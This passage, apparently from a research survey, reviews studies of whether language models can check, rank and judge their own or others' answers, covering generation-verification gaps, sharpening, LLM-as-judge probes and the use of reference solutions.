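Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, using real events from 2002 to 2024. They asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which get heavy media coverage, basketball scores, which get less, and winning lottery numbers, which get very little. For the most obscure events, models could neither state nor verify the facts. With more coverage, they could verify the facts but not state them, and with more still, they could do both. They could not do both for lottery numbers from any year. The table gives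 averages over the three subjects, with the models at low reasoning effort.

| Model | States the fact correctly | Accepts the true version | Rejects a false version | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
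| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time, while a guess at a basketball score is almost never right. Davidson and colleagues report a 39-point gap for GPT 5.4 nano, the largest gap in its model family, even though it verified facts less accurately than a coin toss would. It scored zero at stating facts partly because it often refused to answer.

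Verification does have an advantage for better-known facts. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a basketball score from 2013, and Alice is right. When asked for such a score, GPT 5.4 gives the correct one about half the time. It accepts 80% of true scores and rejects 88% of false ones. If its checks of Alice's and Bob's scores are independent, it accepts only Alice's about 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

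Reasoning for longer did not help models recall facts. GPT 5.4 stated 45% of facts correctly at both low and medium reasoning effort. At medium effort, it accepted more of the true versions (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61%, down from 64%). Recalling facts differs in this way from problems like factoring, where more computation can produce an answer the model did not already have.

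These tests do not show that a model can catch its own factual mistakes, because the researchers supplied the false versions. A model that gives a wrong answer has already treated it as plausible. Song and colleagues filtered models' own attempts and found no gap for the Qwen2 models on a set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues, who note this result, suggest that the models had learned those facts well enough for the gap to close. The models may instead have accepted their own errors.

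### Sharpening: more computation without new evidence

Models can sometimes improve their answers without new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as sharpening, or moving probability onto the responses the model already rates most highly. The rating could be a grade the model gives or the number of attempts that agree on an answer. Their theory uses the simplest rating, the probability the model assigns to the whole response.

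A model can easily compute the probability of a given response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most probable response is much harder. Huang and colleagues show that it is NP-hard in the worst case.

Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, can miss the most probable complete response. Suppose a response can start with token A, at 55%, or token B, at 45%. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response that starts with A has a probability of 5.5%. B has only one continuation, so that response has a probability of 45%. Greedy decoding chooses A and therefore misses the most probable response. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable response only if that response has a probability above one half.

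A simple way to sharpen is to draw many attempts and keep the most probable one. Huang and colleagues drew up to 50 attempts per question, on tasks that included mathematics, logic and university-level science. For every combination of model and task, this beat using a single sampled attempt, and for many it also beat greedy decoding. The method sometimes failed with weak models, whose probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. It also failed when it favoured short responses that skipped the working.

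They then trained models on the selected attempts, so that a single attempt would be as good as a selected one. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, rose by 19% on competition mathematics but only 2% on grade-school problems, relative to its original accuracy with greedy decoding. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they are probably somewhat too high.

Sharpening by sampling works only if the model produces its highest-rated response often enough. If that response has a one-in-a-thousand probability, finding it takes about a thousand attempts. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow roughly in proportion to the average of one divided by this probability, although methods that actively explore can sometimes do better. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) shows that if a model has too little confidence in its best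 responses, no single round of training on its own ratings can reliably improve it.

When a model checks its own work without new input, its verdict depends only on the prompt, the attempt, the weights and chance. In the sorting example, none of these would be different if the user had wanted ascending order. Each verdict therefore has the same probability whichever order the user wanted, and Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities of the three orders at 60%, 30% and 10%. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. Self-checking can still help with factoring, where the problem determines the answer, but whether models use self-checking well is a question for experiments.

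Sharpening can make a model worse, because it makes the most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is right. One version uses the power distribution, which raises each response's probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 4, the sorting probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 94%, 6% and 0.07%, so the order the user wanted almost disappears. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) connects this distribution with the account by Huang and colleagues, in which the gain is computational and good responses become easier to sample.

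Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested how much of the benefit comes from the power distribution itself. Existing sampling methods did not reach that distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and a much simpler method, which periodically kept the most probable partial responses, reproduced most of those methods' gains. Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the distribution with α = 4 much more closely. Accuracy exceeded that of ordinary low-temperature sampling, which favours probable tokens one at a time, only when the original model was already fairly well suited to the task. The sharpening account predicts this, because strengthening a model's most probable answers helps only if they tend to be right.

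### Does judging need a smaller model?

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose the Semantic Capacity Asymmetry Hypothesis, which holds that evaluating an answer requires much less model capacity than generating one. They argue that writing a solution involves planning and keeping track of many steps, while judging one may only require noticing an inconsistency. If they are right, a small model could judge work that it could not have written.

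Li and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer mathematics and science questions, and had a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, grade the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including logic and factual accuracy. They then gave small models the same answers and grading instructions, and compared the grades these models wrote with the predictions of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it reads.

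The probes agreed with DeepSeek-V3 much better than the written grades did. When Qwen3-1.7B graded the logic of solutions to competition mathematics problems, its written grades separated high quality from low with an F1 score of 51%, compared with 84% for a probe of the same model. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100%. In a separate test, using probes to select training examples for another model worked about as well as using DeepSeek-V3's grades. The small models evidently compute more about the quality of an answer than their written grades show.

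But the probes learned to predict DeepSeek-V3's grades, which may be wrong. Some of the samples were also very small. To get equal numbers of each grade, Li and colleagues had to cut the set used for the fluency of grade-school solutions to 85 examples, only 17 of which were for testing.

The probes also transferred poorly to other problems. A probe for logic that was trained on competition mathematics scored 27% on grade-school problems, compared with 73% for one trained on grade-school problems. Always answering "low quality" would score about 45%, and six of the ten transfer results were no higher than that. The probes may have relied on features specific to each set of problems instead of general features of good solutions.

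The comparison also favours judging, because the probes were trained on grades from a far larger model, while the small models got no similar help with writing solutions. A fairer test of the hypothesis would be to train small models of several sizes on both tasks and find the smallest that could do each well.

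## Can a model judge its own answers when it is told nothing new?

Usually it can, but the gain is small. When a model ranks or filters its own attempts given only the task, accuracy tends to rise by several points but stays well below what a perfect judge would achieve. On some tasks it doesn't rise at all. Results from 2024 don't carry over directly to the models of 2026, many of which already check their work while writing a first answer.

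### The first systematic measurements

Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap, the accuracy a model gains by filtering its attempts, in seven families of base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions. Each model made 128 attempts at every problem and judged each attempt once. The researchers compared several ways of judging: the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a written assessment ending in a verdict or a score out of ten, and a knockout tournament between attempts.

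On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing under nearly every method, even though they could solve some of the problems. Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters did gain 3.4 points when the researchers kept only the attempts it rated most likely to be correct.

Among larger models that wrote out an assessment and a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining, but the gap in percentage points did not. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points from each of three methods of grading attempts one at a time, and 3.7 points when an attempt had to pass all three. Every model also scored its own answers generously, most often giving ten out of ten.

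A finished Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, so Sudoku should be an ideal case for self-checking. Song and colleagues used 288 four-by-four puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% in single attempts, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing, because it could not check grids reliably. Model size does not explain the lack of a gap on questions of fact, where the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly and still gained less than one percentage point.

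The gains also ran out quickly when models trained on the attempts they had accepted. In four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on grade-school word problems fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in large and small models. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models had become more consistent but had lost some of their rare correct answers. Song and colleagues suggest that the models lost these answers because they could not recognise them as correct and so left them out of the training data.

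In an early study, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues directly compared generating an answer with picking the best of several earlier ones. They argued that a model can improve on its own output only if it is better at picking than at generating, and found that models struggled with picking.

### Choosing among several attempts

Newer models still fail to choose many of their correct answers. Jain had GPT-5.4-mini attempt each of 86 AIME problems eight times. At least one attempt was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the attempt the model selected was right on only 36 (41.9%). Jain calls this shortfall a self-verification cliff.

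The same figures show that self-selection helped somewhat. Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the possible improvement, which implies that a single attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. Self-selection therefore raised the model's success rate by about seven percentage points, out of a possible twenty. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Majority voting did not close the shortfall either, because the wrong answers varied so much. Jain also reports that the stronger of the two models had the larger shortfall and concludes that the problem grows with capability, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

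A model can do considerably better if it puts far more effort into judging. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model without a thinking mode, make 200 attempts at each problem and check each attempt up to 50 times. In each check, the model first rewrote the attempt as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then searched it for errors. If the top three attempts had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared each pair of them 100 times.

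On one AIME exam of 15 problems, Gemini solved one problem with a single attempt, four by majority vote and eight by self-checking. At least one of its 200 attempts was correct on 11 problems, so self-checking achieved 70% of the gain over a single attempt that perfect selection would have. On one problem, 124 of the 200 attempts answered 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601, so the majority vote chose 1. The model's checks accepted the correct attempt 98% of the time and each attempt that answered 1 at most 36% of the time.

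The researchers estimate that this cost roughly $650 per question, and the AIME result comes from one run on 15 problems. On 500 easier competition problems, self-checking solved 467, slightly more than the 460 solved by voting. Without the pairwise comparisons, it solved 457, slightly fewer than voting. Comparing two attempts helps because errors are likely where the attempts disagree, and models overlook many errors when they have to locate them on their own.

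Among problems with at least one correct attempt, Gemini chose correctly more often as the number of attempts grew, even though it also had more wrong answers to reject. The researchers attribute this to a larger pool being more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly written and complete, which is easier to recognise.

Models can also train on the solutions they accept. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) gave Qwen3 models questions without answers, had them write eight solutions to each, and kept for training only the solutions that passed three kinds of check. The model first predicted the question from the solution and compared its prediction with the real question. It then checked the solution's facts and logic, and finally whether the answer was correct. Each check was run five times, and a solution had to pass every time.

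Using these checks at test time raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 59.3% to 68.0% on the 2026 AIME and from 39.3% to 45.3% on another mathematics competition, but required up to 168 calls to the model per problem. Training the model on the accepted solutions raised accuracy slightly more, to 69.3% and 46.0%, with a single call per problem. When Lee and Liang trained the model on unfiltered solutions to coding problems, it performed worse than before training.

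Some of these gains may come from something other than judging. Lee and Liang discarded solutions that broke off before giving an answer, so the models may partly have learned to finish in time. They also used benchmarks with known answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep. But the form of the check also affected the gains, which neither point explains. Training raised mathematics scores by an average of 8.4 points with the three-part check, compared with 4.9 points when the model simply answered whether each solution was correct, again five times.

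### Does learning to solve problems teach a model to judge?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models in two ways on the same mathematics problems. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. In the other, the model wrote solutions but earned rewards only for correctly judging whether they were right. The researchers balanced the solutions in the second version, half right and half wrong, so that a model could not succeed by always giving the same verdict.

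The table shows how well each model judged solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and how well it solved problems from six benchmarks.

| Model | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
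| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training the models to solve problems did not improve the smallest model's judgement and made the middle one's worse. After training to judge answers, all three models solved problems about as well as they did after training to solve them, and their solutions were much shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge teaches a model to solve, but not the other way round.

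The largest model does not fit this conclusion well. Training it to solve problems improved its judging by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training it to judge did (5.0 points). The asymmetry may therefore be limited to small models, and Chen and colleagues did not test any larger ones. The two versions had similar average scores at solving, but their results differed by benchmark. The version trained to judge did worse on the 2025 AIME (11.7% against 18.1%) but better on the 2024 AIME (19.4% against 16.3%).

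Practice at judging might improve solving because a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict can solve the problem itself and compare answers. Rewarding correct verdicts then also rewards correct solving. The training did provide new information, because the researchers needed reference answers to know which verdicts were right. The models did not have these answers during the tests.

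Better judging helped the models improve on a majority vote. When the smallest model combined its verdicts with a vote over 32 attempts, the version trained to judge gained 1.2 and 1.4 points on two of four benchmarks and got one more problem right on the AIME. The untrained version and the version trained to solve gained almost nothing, and on one benchmark they lost 3.6 and 2.2 points respectively.

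### Answering from a passage

Many questions test what a model remembers, which makes it hard to compare answering with judging. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, avoided this by giving two models a passage containing the needed information. Each model answered a question about the passage, then judged its own answer with the passage still available. On three of four benchmarks, the models answered correctly more often than they judged correctly. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

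If a model approved every answer, its accuracy as a judge would equal the share of answers that were correct. On three benchmarks, the models' judgments were less accurate than that.

The judgements may still have been useful as a filter. The verifier in the worked example, which accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, labels less accurately than the model answers once the model's accuracy is above about 78%, but filtering with it still helps. MuSiQue might be the exception simply because it is the hardest of the four, and wrong answers are common enough there for most rejections to be correct. Testing whether judging was easier on MuSiQue would require comparing how often the models accepted right and wrong answers.

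Bandyopadhyay also fine-tuned the models and got different results from Chen and colleagues. Training the models to answer made them accept too many answers, and training them to judge made them worse at answering. Finding an answer in a passage takes little reasoning, so practice at judging answers may do little to improve answering.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

A judge that checks only the final answer misses faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. To test for this, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning in one of four ways while keeping the answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, removed a premise from the question so that the solution relied on a fact the question no longer stated, or had a model write a circular argument.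 Nine models and 195 people graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. Any lower grade counted as detecting the flaw.

| Grader | Solves the problem | Accepts a sound solution | Rejects a wrong answer | Rejects flawed reasoning with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's o1 | at least 94.7% | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% | 25.2% |
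| GPT 5 | at least 94.7% | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | at least 94.7% | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% | 83.4% |

People were about six points worse at catching the flawed reasoning than at solving the problems, and GPT 5 was more than 40 points worse. Grading took people less time than solving, but the models wrote more tokens when grading these flawed solutions than when solving.

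The size of the difference depends partly on how good the graders were at solving the problems, though. Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine models, caught a larger share of the flaws than people did, and its gap is larger only because it solves nearly everything. People also had an easier set of only grade-school problems, while the models' set included competition problems. And people marked down 17% of sound solutions, so they may have rejected some flawed ones by luck. Balanced accuracy on the sound and flawed solutions is 79% for people, at least 71% for GPT 5 and at least 87% for Claude Fable 5.

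Some flaws were also less clear than others. The models caught most of the circular arguments but did badly when a step was missing, and people were close to chance on those as well. How much working a solution may leave out depends partly on convention, although graders were instructed to penalise missing steps.

A model can fail in these ways and still have a positive generation-verification gap. Accepting a badly argued solution with the right answer does no harm when only final answers count. It does matter when people need the reasoning itself, as in a proof, or when a model trains on solutions it has accepted and learns their faults.

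### When another model judges better

A judge from a different family of models usually helps more than the model that wrote the answer. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much accuracy rose when only the solutions the judge accepted were kept. The gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions, somewhat larger when they judged those of other models in the same family, and largest when they judged those of other families. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, training for reasoning made models better at judging other families' solutions but reduced the gain from judging their own, because they accepted more of their own mistakes.

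Using a judge from a different model family is not enough by itself to improve accuracy. In Jain's experiment, a stronger judge from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 points compared with self-selection, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. The experiment used 86 problems, so these differences amount to three problems and two problems, and could easily be due to chance.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, give firmer evidence on strength. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Three patterns stood out:

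- **Harder problems led judges to reject more correct answers.** The difficulty of a problem had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong ones.
- **Stronger authors made mistakes that were harder to catch.** Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared authors on the same problems, so the stronger model's mistakes were not simply on harder questions.
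- **Better solvers were generally better judges, but not everywhere.** On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved in step with solving. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%, however good the judge was at solving.

A judge improves accuracy most when the model writing the answers is fairly weak and the problems are neither trivial nor very hard. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. On very easy problems, very hard problems, or answers from strong models, GPT-4o improved accuracy only slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker judge, because neither improved it much.

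When a model judges its own answers, the writer is exactly as strong as the judge. As models improve, they get better at judging, but the mistakes they have to catch also become more plausible. That would explain why Lu and colleagues found no tendency for better solvers to gain more from judging their own answers.

### Why models accept their own mistakes

The most obvious cause is that the model writing the answer and the model judging it share misconceptions. A model that misapplies a formula when answering will also approve of it when judging. Lu and colleagues looked for this by measuring how similar two models' solutions were. The more similar the solutions, the more often one model accepted the other's mistakes, and the less it gained across model families from judging them. This evidence is only correlational. Strong models write similar solutions because they are usually right, and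 their mistakes are harder to catch anyway. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare equally strong models whose solutions resemble the judge's to different degrees.

Case studies by Zhou and colleagues suggest why strong models' mistakes are so persuasive. A weak model's answer often contradicts itself, and the judge can notice the contradiction. When a strong model misses a case early on, the rest of its reasoning tends to be consistent with that mistake, so the finished solution reads like a correct one.

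Many models also judge by solving the problem again and comparing answers. If a model makes the same mistake both times, the answers match and it misses the mistake. If the judge gets a hard problem wrong, it may reject a correct answer, which fits the first of Zhou and colleagues' patterns. If the answer is right, the judge may stop checking the reasoning, which Sun and colleagues call answer confirmation bias. In one of their examples, a circular solution to a problem about toy cars and trucks invoked a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserted the answer, 20. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation that was not in the solution.

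Sun and colleagues tested whether the answer itself caused such verdicts. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and raised the correct final answer by one, for example from 20 to 21. They recorded the model's internal activity at the new answer, then inserted it while the model read the original solution. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed from valid to invalid, which shows that the correct answer was often necessary for the model to accept the solution. This is weaker evidence that the correct answer had kept the model from detecting the flaw, because a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution even if the model has detected no other error.

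They also trained probes on the models' internal activity. For the open model GPT-oss-20B, a probe could tell sound from flawed reasoning with 89% accuracy in cases the model had judged correctly, but did worse than chance on flawed solutions the model had accepted. The probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict, since the verdict always matched the truth in the first group. A second probe, trained on all the cases, is better evidence, and it was also close to chance on the accepted flaws. Li and colleagues found that small models' internal activity holds more information about an answer's quality than their written grades show, but in these cases it apparently held little more.

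A model may also make little use of the answer it is judging. Bandyopadhyay measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its text, and found that models attended three to five times less to the passage when judging an answer than when writing one. They barely attended to the answer itself. Attention is only a rough guide to which text affects the output, but a model that uses neither the passage nor the answer can base its judgment on little except how plausible "yes" seems given the question.

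A model can judge answers by their style instead of reading them carefully. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), eight models compared pairs of answers to mathematics problems. They tended to choose the answer from the better model even when that answer was wrong. Simple features of the language, such as common sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, alone predicted 70% of their decisions. Such cues give a model little help in judging several of its own attempts, since it wrote them all in much the same style.

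Finally, a model may gain little from judging its answer because it already checked it while writing. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging themselves afterwards, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something. Counting phrases is a crude way to detect checking, and Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that much of this apparent checking has little effect on the final answer. Lee and Liang's results also show that Qwen3 can still gain from judging itself repeatedly and in several ways, even though a single extra check seems to add little to what a thinking model has already done.

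### What predicts whether judging helps

The gap on a problem is positive only if the judge accepts a larger share of right attempts than of wrong ones, so the judge must be able to detect some difference between the two.

The kind of task is one of the better predictors of the gain. Across all their pairings, Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in competition and grade-school mathematics, Sudoku, and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Gains were smaller for common sense, specialist science and social science, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. They were also smaller for matrix multiplication, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a shortcut for checking. Multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results is such a shortcut, but it helps only if the model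 uses it.

A model's skill at solving problems is a less reliable guide. Lin, Wei and colleagues, in *Do Before You Judge*, compared answering with judging in 11 models on 21 tasks and found only a weak correlation, mainly because verdicts depended heavily on the particular response. Zhou and colleagues found a strong overall correlation, but they averaged each judge's results over answers from many authors, which would smooth out such variation. Neither correlation is much of a guide to self-judgement, where a better judge also faces mistakes that are harder to spot. Song and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap did not rise with a model's accuracy under any method of judging.

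Lin and colleagues propose having the judge answer the question first and use that answer as a reference, which ties its judging more closely to its ability to answer. This should help when the judge is likely to be right and only the final answer matters. However, Sun and colleagues blame this habit for missed flaws in reasoning, and if the model repeats its original mistake when it answers as the judge, the reference will also be wrong.

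Judging can make results worse when a wrong answer seems more plausible than the right one. On the harder reading and logic problems in Zhou and colleagues' tests, which models solved only 10% to 30% of the time, the judges' balanced accuracy was below 50%. They accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, so picking an attempt at random would have been safer than using their verdicts. A likely reason is that most models reach the same wrong answer on such problems, and a judge that works the problem out again reaches it too.

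## What can a model do once it has seen the correct answer or solution?

With a worked solution in its prompt, a model solves problems it otherwise almost never solves, recovers from mistakes more often, and grades answers much more reliably. The solution helps less with finding the mistake in an attempt, where small models hardly improve. A model that would get the problem wrong can rely on the solution instead of its own result. But it can copy steps from the solution or compare final answers without examining the attempt, so better results don't always mean better judgement.

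### Solving and recovering

The most careful test so far is Qiu and Agarwal's audit at Meta, published in October 2026. It follows a worked solution through four stages of self-distillation, from the informed model's prompt to the trained student's unaided answers. The first stage, Source, tests only whether the informed model can use the solution.

Qiu and Agarwal tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all in thinking mode, and varied only the prompt. The first prompt contained just the problem. The second added the problem's worked solution and told the model to understand each step, derive the answer independently, and not copy or paraphrase. The third gave the same instructions but included the solution to a different problem. If solution-like text or the longer instructions were enough to improve a model's performance, the third prompt would help too.

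For the solving test, each model made 12 attempts at each of 2,242 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of school competition problems. A program that compares final answers found no correct attempt on 125, 62 and 53 problems for the three models, from smallest to largest. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, then read all the attempts on those problems and found correct ones that the program had missed, which left 111, 44 and 35 problems unsolved. Each model then made four new attempts at its unsolved problems with each prompt.

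The recovery test used problems from another collection, OpenThoughts, that a model solved on only some attempts. The same two judges marked the first 128-token stretch with a mathematical error. Qiu and Agarwal cut 50 attempts per model just after the error and had the model continue from there. A continuation counted as a recovery only if it repaired or abandoned the error and reached a valid solution.

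| Test | Model | Problem only | Another problem's solution | The right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving unsolved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |
| Recovering after an error | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.5% | 41.5% | 74.5% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 51.0% | 88.5% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 53.5% | 88.5% |

The benefit clearly comes from the content of the solution. Another problem's solution changed solving by less than two points and made recovery 7 to 15 points worse, perhaps because the model tried to use it. The gains in recovery, between 22.5 and 26 points, look much smaller than the gains in solving, but the models had less room to improve because they often recovered unaided. The right solution turned 39% to 64% of the failures into successes in the solving test and 50% to 69% in the recovery test. (The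 three models' solving scores aren't comparable with one another, because each model had a different set of unsolved problems.)

Oddly, models given the full solution still failed on 36% to 59% of attempts at the hard problems. The instruction to derive the answer independently may have misled some of them. The grading was also strict, since problems that asked for a proof or a construction required a valid derivation. Qiu and Agarwal repeated the recovery test on MATH problems that the models sometimes solved, using a program that checked only the final answers. Models given the solution succeeded 92.5% to 97.5% of the time, compared with 26% to 39% without it.

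### How much of this is copying?

Qiu and Agarwal used GPT-5.6-Sol to check how often the informed models merely reproduced the solution. It compared pairs of answers to the same MATH problem, one written with the solution and one without. It received the problem and its solution, but no information about which prompt produced each answer. It confirmed 105 cases in which only the informed answer was correct.

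In 35 of these cases (33.3%), the answer closely reproduced distinctive steps of the supplied solution, despite the instruction not to copy. Only 48 answers (45.7%) justified their reasoning well enough to stand alone. In 23 cases the model switched to a new approach, and in 12 it kept its approach and fixed a local fault. Copying was somewhat more common with thinking mode off, at 42.5% of 80 confirmed cases.

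On OpenThoughts, by contrast, only 10% of the confirmed improvements were close reproductions, and 87.5% stood alone. The sample is small because the auditor confirmed only 40 of the 150 pairs that a program had labelled as improvements, which also shows how unreliable automatic checks of final answers can be. The two audits used slightly different categories as well. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the amount of copying depends heavily on the problems, so a figure from one dataset is a poor guide to another.

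The informed models did more than copy the answer they had read. In thinking mode, their answers to the MATH problems averaged about 11,000 tokens, compared with about 18,000 for answers written without the solution, so they evidently still did a good deal of work. But an answer can stand alone and still take its central idea from the solution, and an auditor who reads only the finished text can't tell whether the model would have found that idea on its own.

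### Finding the mistake

Qiu and Agarwal tested error recognition separately, because a model can recover from an error without noticing it. They took two openings from each of 200 attempts per model, one ending before the error and one ending after it. The informed model had to say whether each opening already showed an error. The table gives the results without and with the solution.

| Model | Accepts the sound opening (without / with) | Flags the faulty opening (without / with) | Gets both right (without / with) |
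|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56% / 65% | 23% / 25.5% | 9.5% / 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% / 82% | 14.5% / 13% | 9% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% / 89% | 18.5% / 16.5% | 14% / 12.5% |

Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both openings right 25% of the time. With the solution, the 8-billion-parameter model flagged 16.5% of the faulty openings and at most 11% of the sound ones, so its verdicts barely depended on whether there was an error. Seeing the solution did not reliably change how often any of the models got both openings right. In a smaller repetition on MATH, with 50 attempts per model, the largest model flagged 40% of the faulty openings without the solution and 20% with it.

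Formatting explains some of the poor scores, but not most of them. Verdicts in the wrong format counted as wrong, and these made up about a fifth of the smallest model's responses but only 3% of the largest model's when it had the solution. Even if that 3% had all been correct verdicts on faulty openings, the largest model would have flagged at most 22.5% of them.

The 4-billion-parameter model flagged only 14.5% of the faulty openings without help, yet it recovered from 66% of the errors in the recovery test, which came from the same kind of attempt. Li found a similar mismatch in Claude 3 Haiku, which corrected far more errors than it flagged. One possible reason is that the openings come from thinking mode, in which models try things out and often take them back. A model may continue past a false line because it can still revise it, and so not report it as an error. The judges who marked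 the errors ignored exploration, but a small model may not distinguish exploration from error in the same way.

### Lining up the solution with the attempt

Larger models do get some help from a solution when they know that the attempt contains an error. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models incorrect step-by-step solutions and asked for the number of the first wrong step. One set had 1,002 attempts at grade-school word problems, and the other, the test portion of PRM800K, had 2,077 attempts at harder competition problems. The models saw the problem and the attempt, either alone, with a reference solution, or with a corrected version of the attempt. To make the corrected version, the same model rewrote the attempt with the reference solution in its prompt, keeping the original method and changing only what was necessary.

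| Model | Grade-school problems: no solution | Reference solution | Corrected attempt | PRM800K: no solution | Reference solution | Corrected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama3-70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
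| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

Choosing a step at random would be right 18.3% of the time on the grade-school problems and 9.5% on PRM800K. All the models except Qwen2.5-72B-Math gained 4 to 15 points on both sets when given the reference solution. This is a real improvement, unlike Qiu and Agarwal's results, but even with the solution the best model missed the first error in about half of the PRM800K attempts.

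Several differences between the studies could explain why the solution helped in one and not in the other. Srivatsa and colleagues used much larger models. The attempts to be checked were short, averaging about 6 steps in one set and 13 in the other, and the models could see each attempt in full, including a final answer that didn't match the reference. Most importantly, every attempt was wrong, so a model could not fail by accepting a wrong attempt as correct. Locating a known error is easier than deciding whether there is one. A score on the first task is therefore a poor predictor of performance on the second.

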